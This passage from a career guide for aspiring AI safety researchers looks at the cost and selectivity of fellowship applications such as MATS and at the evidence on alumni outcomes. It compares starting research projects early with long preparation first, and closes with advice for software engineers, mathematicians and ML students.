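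Applying also takes time. yeedrag (2025), in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, recorded spending 22 hours on one MATS application, including 13 on the parts for individual mentors, and received no offer. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes a successful application by someone with papers in mathematics and automated planning. Astra and OpenAI's fellowship had already rejected this applicant, and eight of the nine MATS mentors or teams on the application did too.

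### Selection or training?

Many alumni of these programmes work in the field. In a 2024 MATS survey of alumni from its first four programmes, 78% of the 72 respondents were working on alignment, either in a job or internship (49%) or independently (29%). Only 46% of alumni replied, so the true share could be anywhere from 36% to 90%, depending on how many of the others worked on alignment. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* gives a more recent MATS figure of 80% for participants from before 2025, but warns that shorter or remote programmes may do worse.

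These percentages don't measure the fellowship's effect, because MATS chooses a few people from thousands, many of whom already have research experience, and some of them would have found a job anyway. In a MATS survey from the third quarter of 2025, 32 alumni said that better research or technical skills had helped them, 30 said a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. Skills were the most common answer, but the other three, which mainly help people get hired, were mentioned 75 times in total. The survey was voluntary, and engaged or successful alumni were more likely to take part.

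MATS's records suggest that its selection is quite imprecise. In three earlier programmes, applications explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings of fellows (MATS, 2026). Scores on a timed coding test predicted who got in. A randomly chosen admitted applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one 70% to 78% of the time. But among fellows, the scores were almost unrelated to mentors' ratings. The analysis recommends giving the test less weight or dropping it. That may be right, but mentors rate only admitted applicants, so the data are little help in judging how applicants with very low scores would have done.

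MATS could test its training fairly by comparing people on its waiting list who never got a place with the lowest-ranked fellows a year later, since the two groups should be similar. Of the 189 people whom mentors ranked for summer 2026, 63 went on the waiting list. With 63 people in each group, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 25 percentage points in the share who work in the field. Combining data from three programmes would lower the detectable difference to about 14 points.

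### Objections to starting early

Nanda's evidence for his approach is largely his experience as a mentor. He reports that MATS fellows who were new to interpretability often published at a leading conference within a few months. They had passed a demanding selection process and he supervised them, so their success is weak evidence of how well the approach works for someone working alone.

A month may be too short to build solid foundations, but this is manageable for small projects. Nanda lets people pause for half a day to learn something they need, and a check with a known answer catches many mistakes. Nanda agrees that the problem is much more serious for people seeking jobs at large companies. He says that his plan prepares people for independent research, and that most industrial labs have a significantly higher engineering standard. Weak engineering is one of the most common reasons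 his team at Google DeepMind turns down promising researchers.

Beginners may also believe false results. Nanda has seen novices become confident in their ideas well before they can recognise the bad ones, and he warns that an exciting result is more likely to be false than a dull one. Suppose 5 of every 100 exciting hypotheses are true, and a learner's experiments confirm 80% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. That gives 4 correct findings and 9.5 false ones, so only about 30% of the confirmed results are true. If undetected bugs double the rate of false confirmations, the share falls to 17%. More preparation would help with the bugs. It would help less with mistakes like the one with the digits, where the code was correct. People learn to look for that kind of mistake by testing their own claims.

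Someone who always works on a mentor's ideas also gets no practice in coming up with their own, although employers want people who need little supervision. A mentor's taste can also be wrong or out of date. Nanda now advises against work on toy models trained on algorithmic tasks and against incremental work on sparse autoencoders, both of which he has done himself. This is a good reason to start proposing questions after the first few mini-projects, and to ask the mentor to explain their judgments.

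Most applicants don't get a mentor through a fellowship. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many programmes accept fewer people than they have room for, so a lack of places doesn't fully explain the shortage. Starting early still makes sense without a fellowship, and Nanda wrote most of his advice for people who have no mentor. People without a mentor still need somebody to criticise their work, such as another learner or the researcher whose paper they extended.

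### Objections to long preparation

Mukobi's route gives people the broad engineering practice that large labs want and lets them try several areas before they specialise. He worries that someone who specialises in a niche too soon may make no useful contribution there, or may get bored and leave.

The main drawback of the seven levels is that they postpone the skills that take longest to learn. At ten hours a week, someone who follows them all reaches original experiments after 14 to 28 months, even if the estimate for level 6 is right. Until then they rarely have to choose a research question. They spend much of their time on code that agents now write well, and some of the methods they learn may be out of date by the end.

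Mukobi also warns that following the guide alone is extremely difficult, and that people may fail for lack of support rather than ability. He recommends having a mentor and meeting regularly with other learners. Support is therefore as important during long preparation as during early research.

Nobody has run an experiment comparing starting projects early with preparing at length first. Still, the case for starting early is stronger for people who can already program and train a simple network, because the main way to reduce the risks of starting early is to practice checking results. Long preparation makes most sense for the engineering skills that a particular job requires, and people can build those skills while working on projects.

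### Three starting points

A **software engineer** has finished level 2 and may already have the deep engineering skill that Nanda's team finds lacking in applicants, but still needs to learn machine learning and experiment design. After a short introductory course, the month of basics followed by mini-projects suits this person well. An engineer who wants to work on large training runs should choose projects that involve training, or reimplement one training method from level 6, because probes on a small model give no practice in training.

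A **mathematician** thinks easily in vectors and matrices but may never have debugged a program. Nanda's month would go badly without Python, so level 2 and the coding in level 3 come first, which might take 100 to 300 hours. After that, it is tempting to keep reading, and Nanda often sees people from academic backgrounds spend months on papers before they write any code. Setting a date for the first mini-project helps prevent this, and even a simple result in the right field would have helped with the formula that MATS used. Mathematicians who want to do theoretical research can skip most of this.

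An **ML student** has usually covered levels 2 to 4, and perhaps level 5, and can start a mini-project at once and learn the interpretability tools along the way. Habits are the larger problem, because much machine learning work aims for higher benchmark scores, while interpretability research tries to explain why a model behaves as it does. Nanda expects even experienced researchers from other fields to have to relearn some of their instincts. Students often have a supervisor who knows nothing about alignment but can still ask what the digit rule would have scored.
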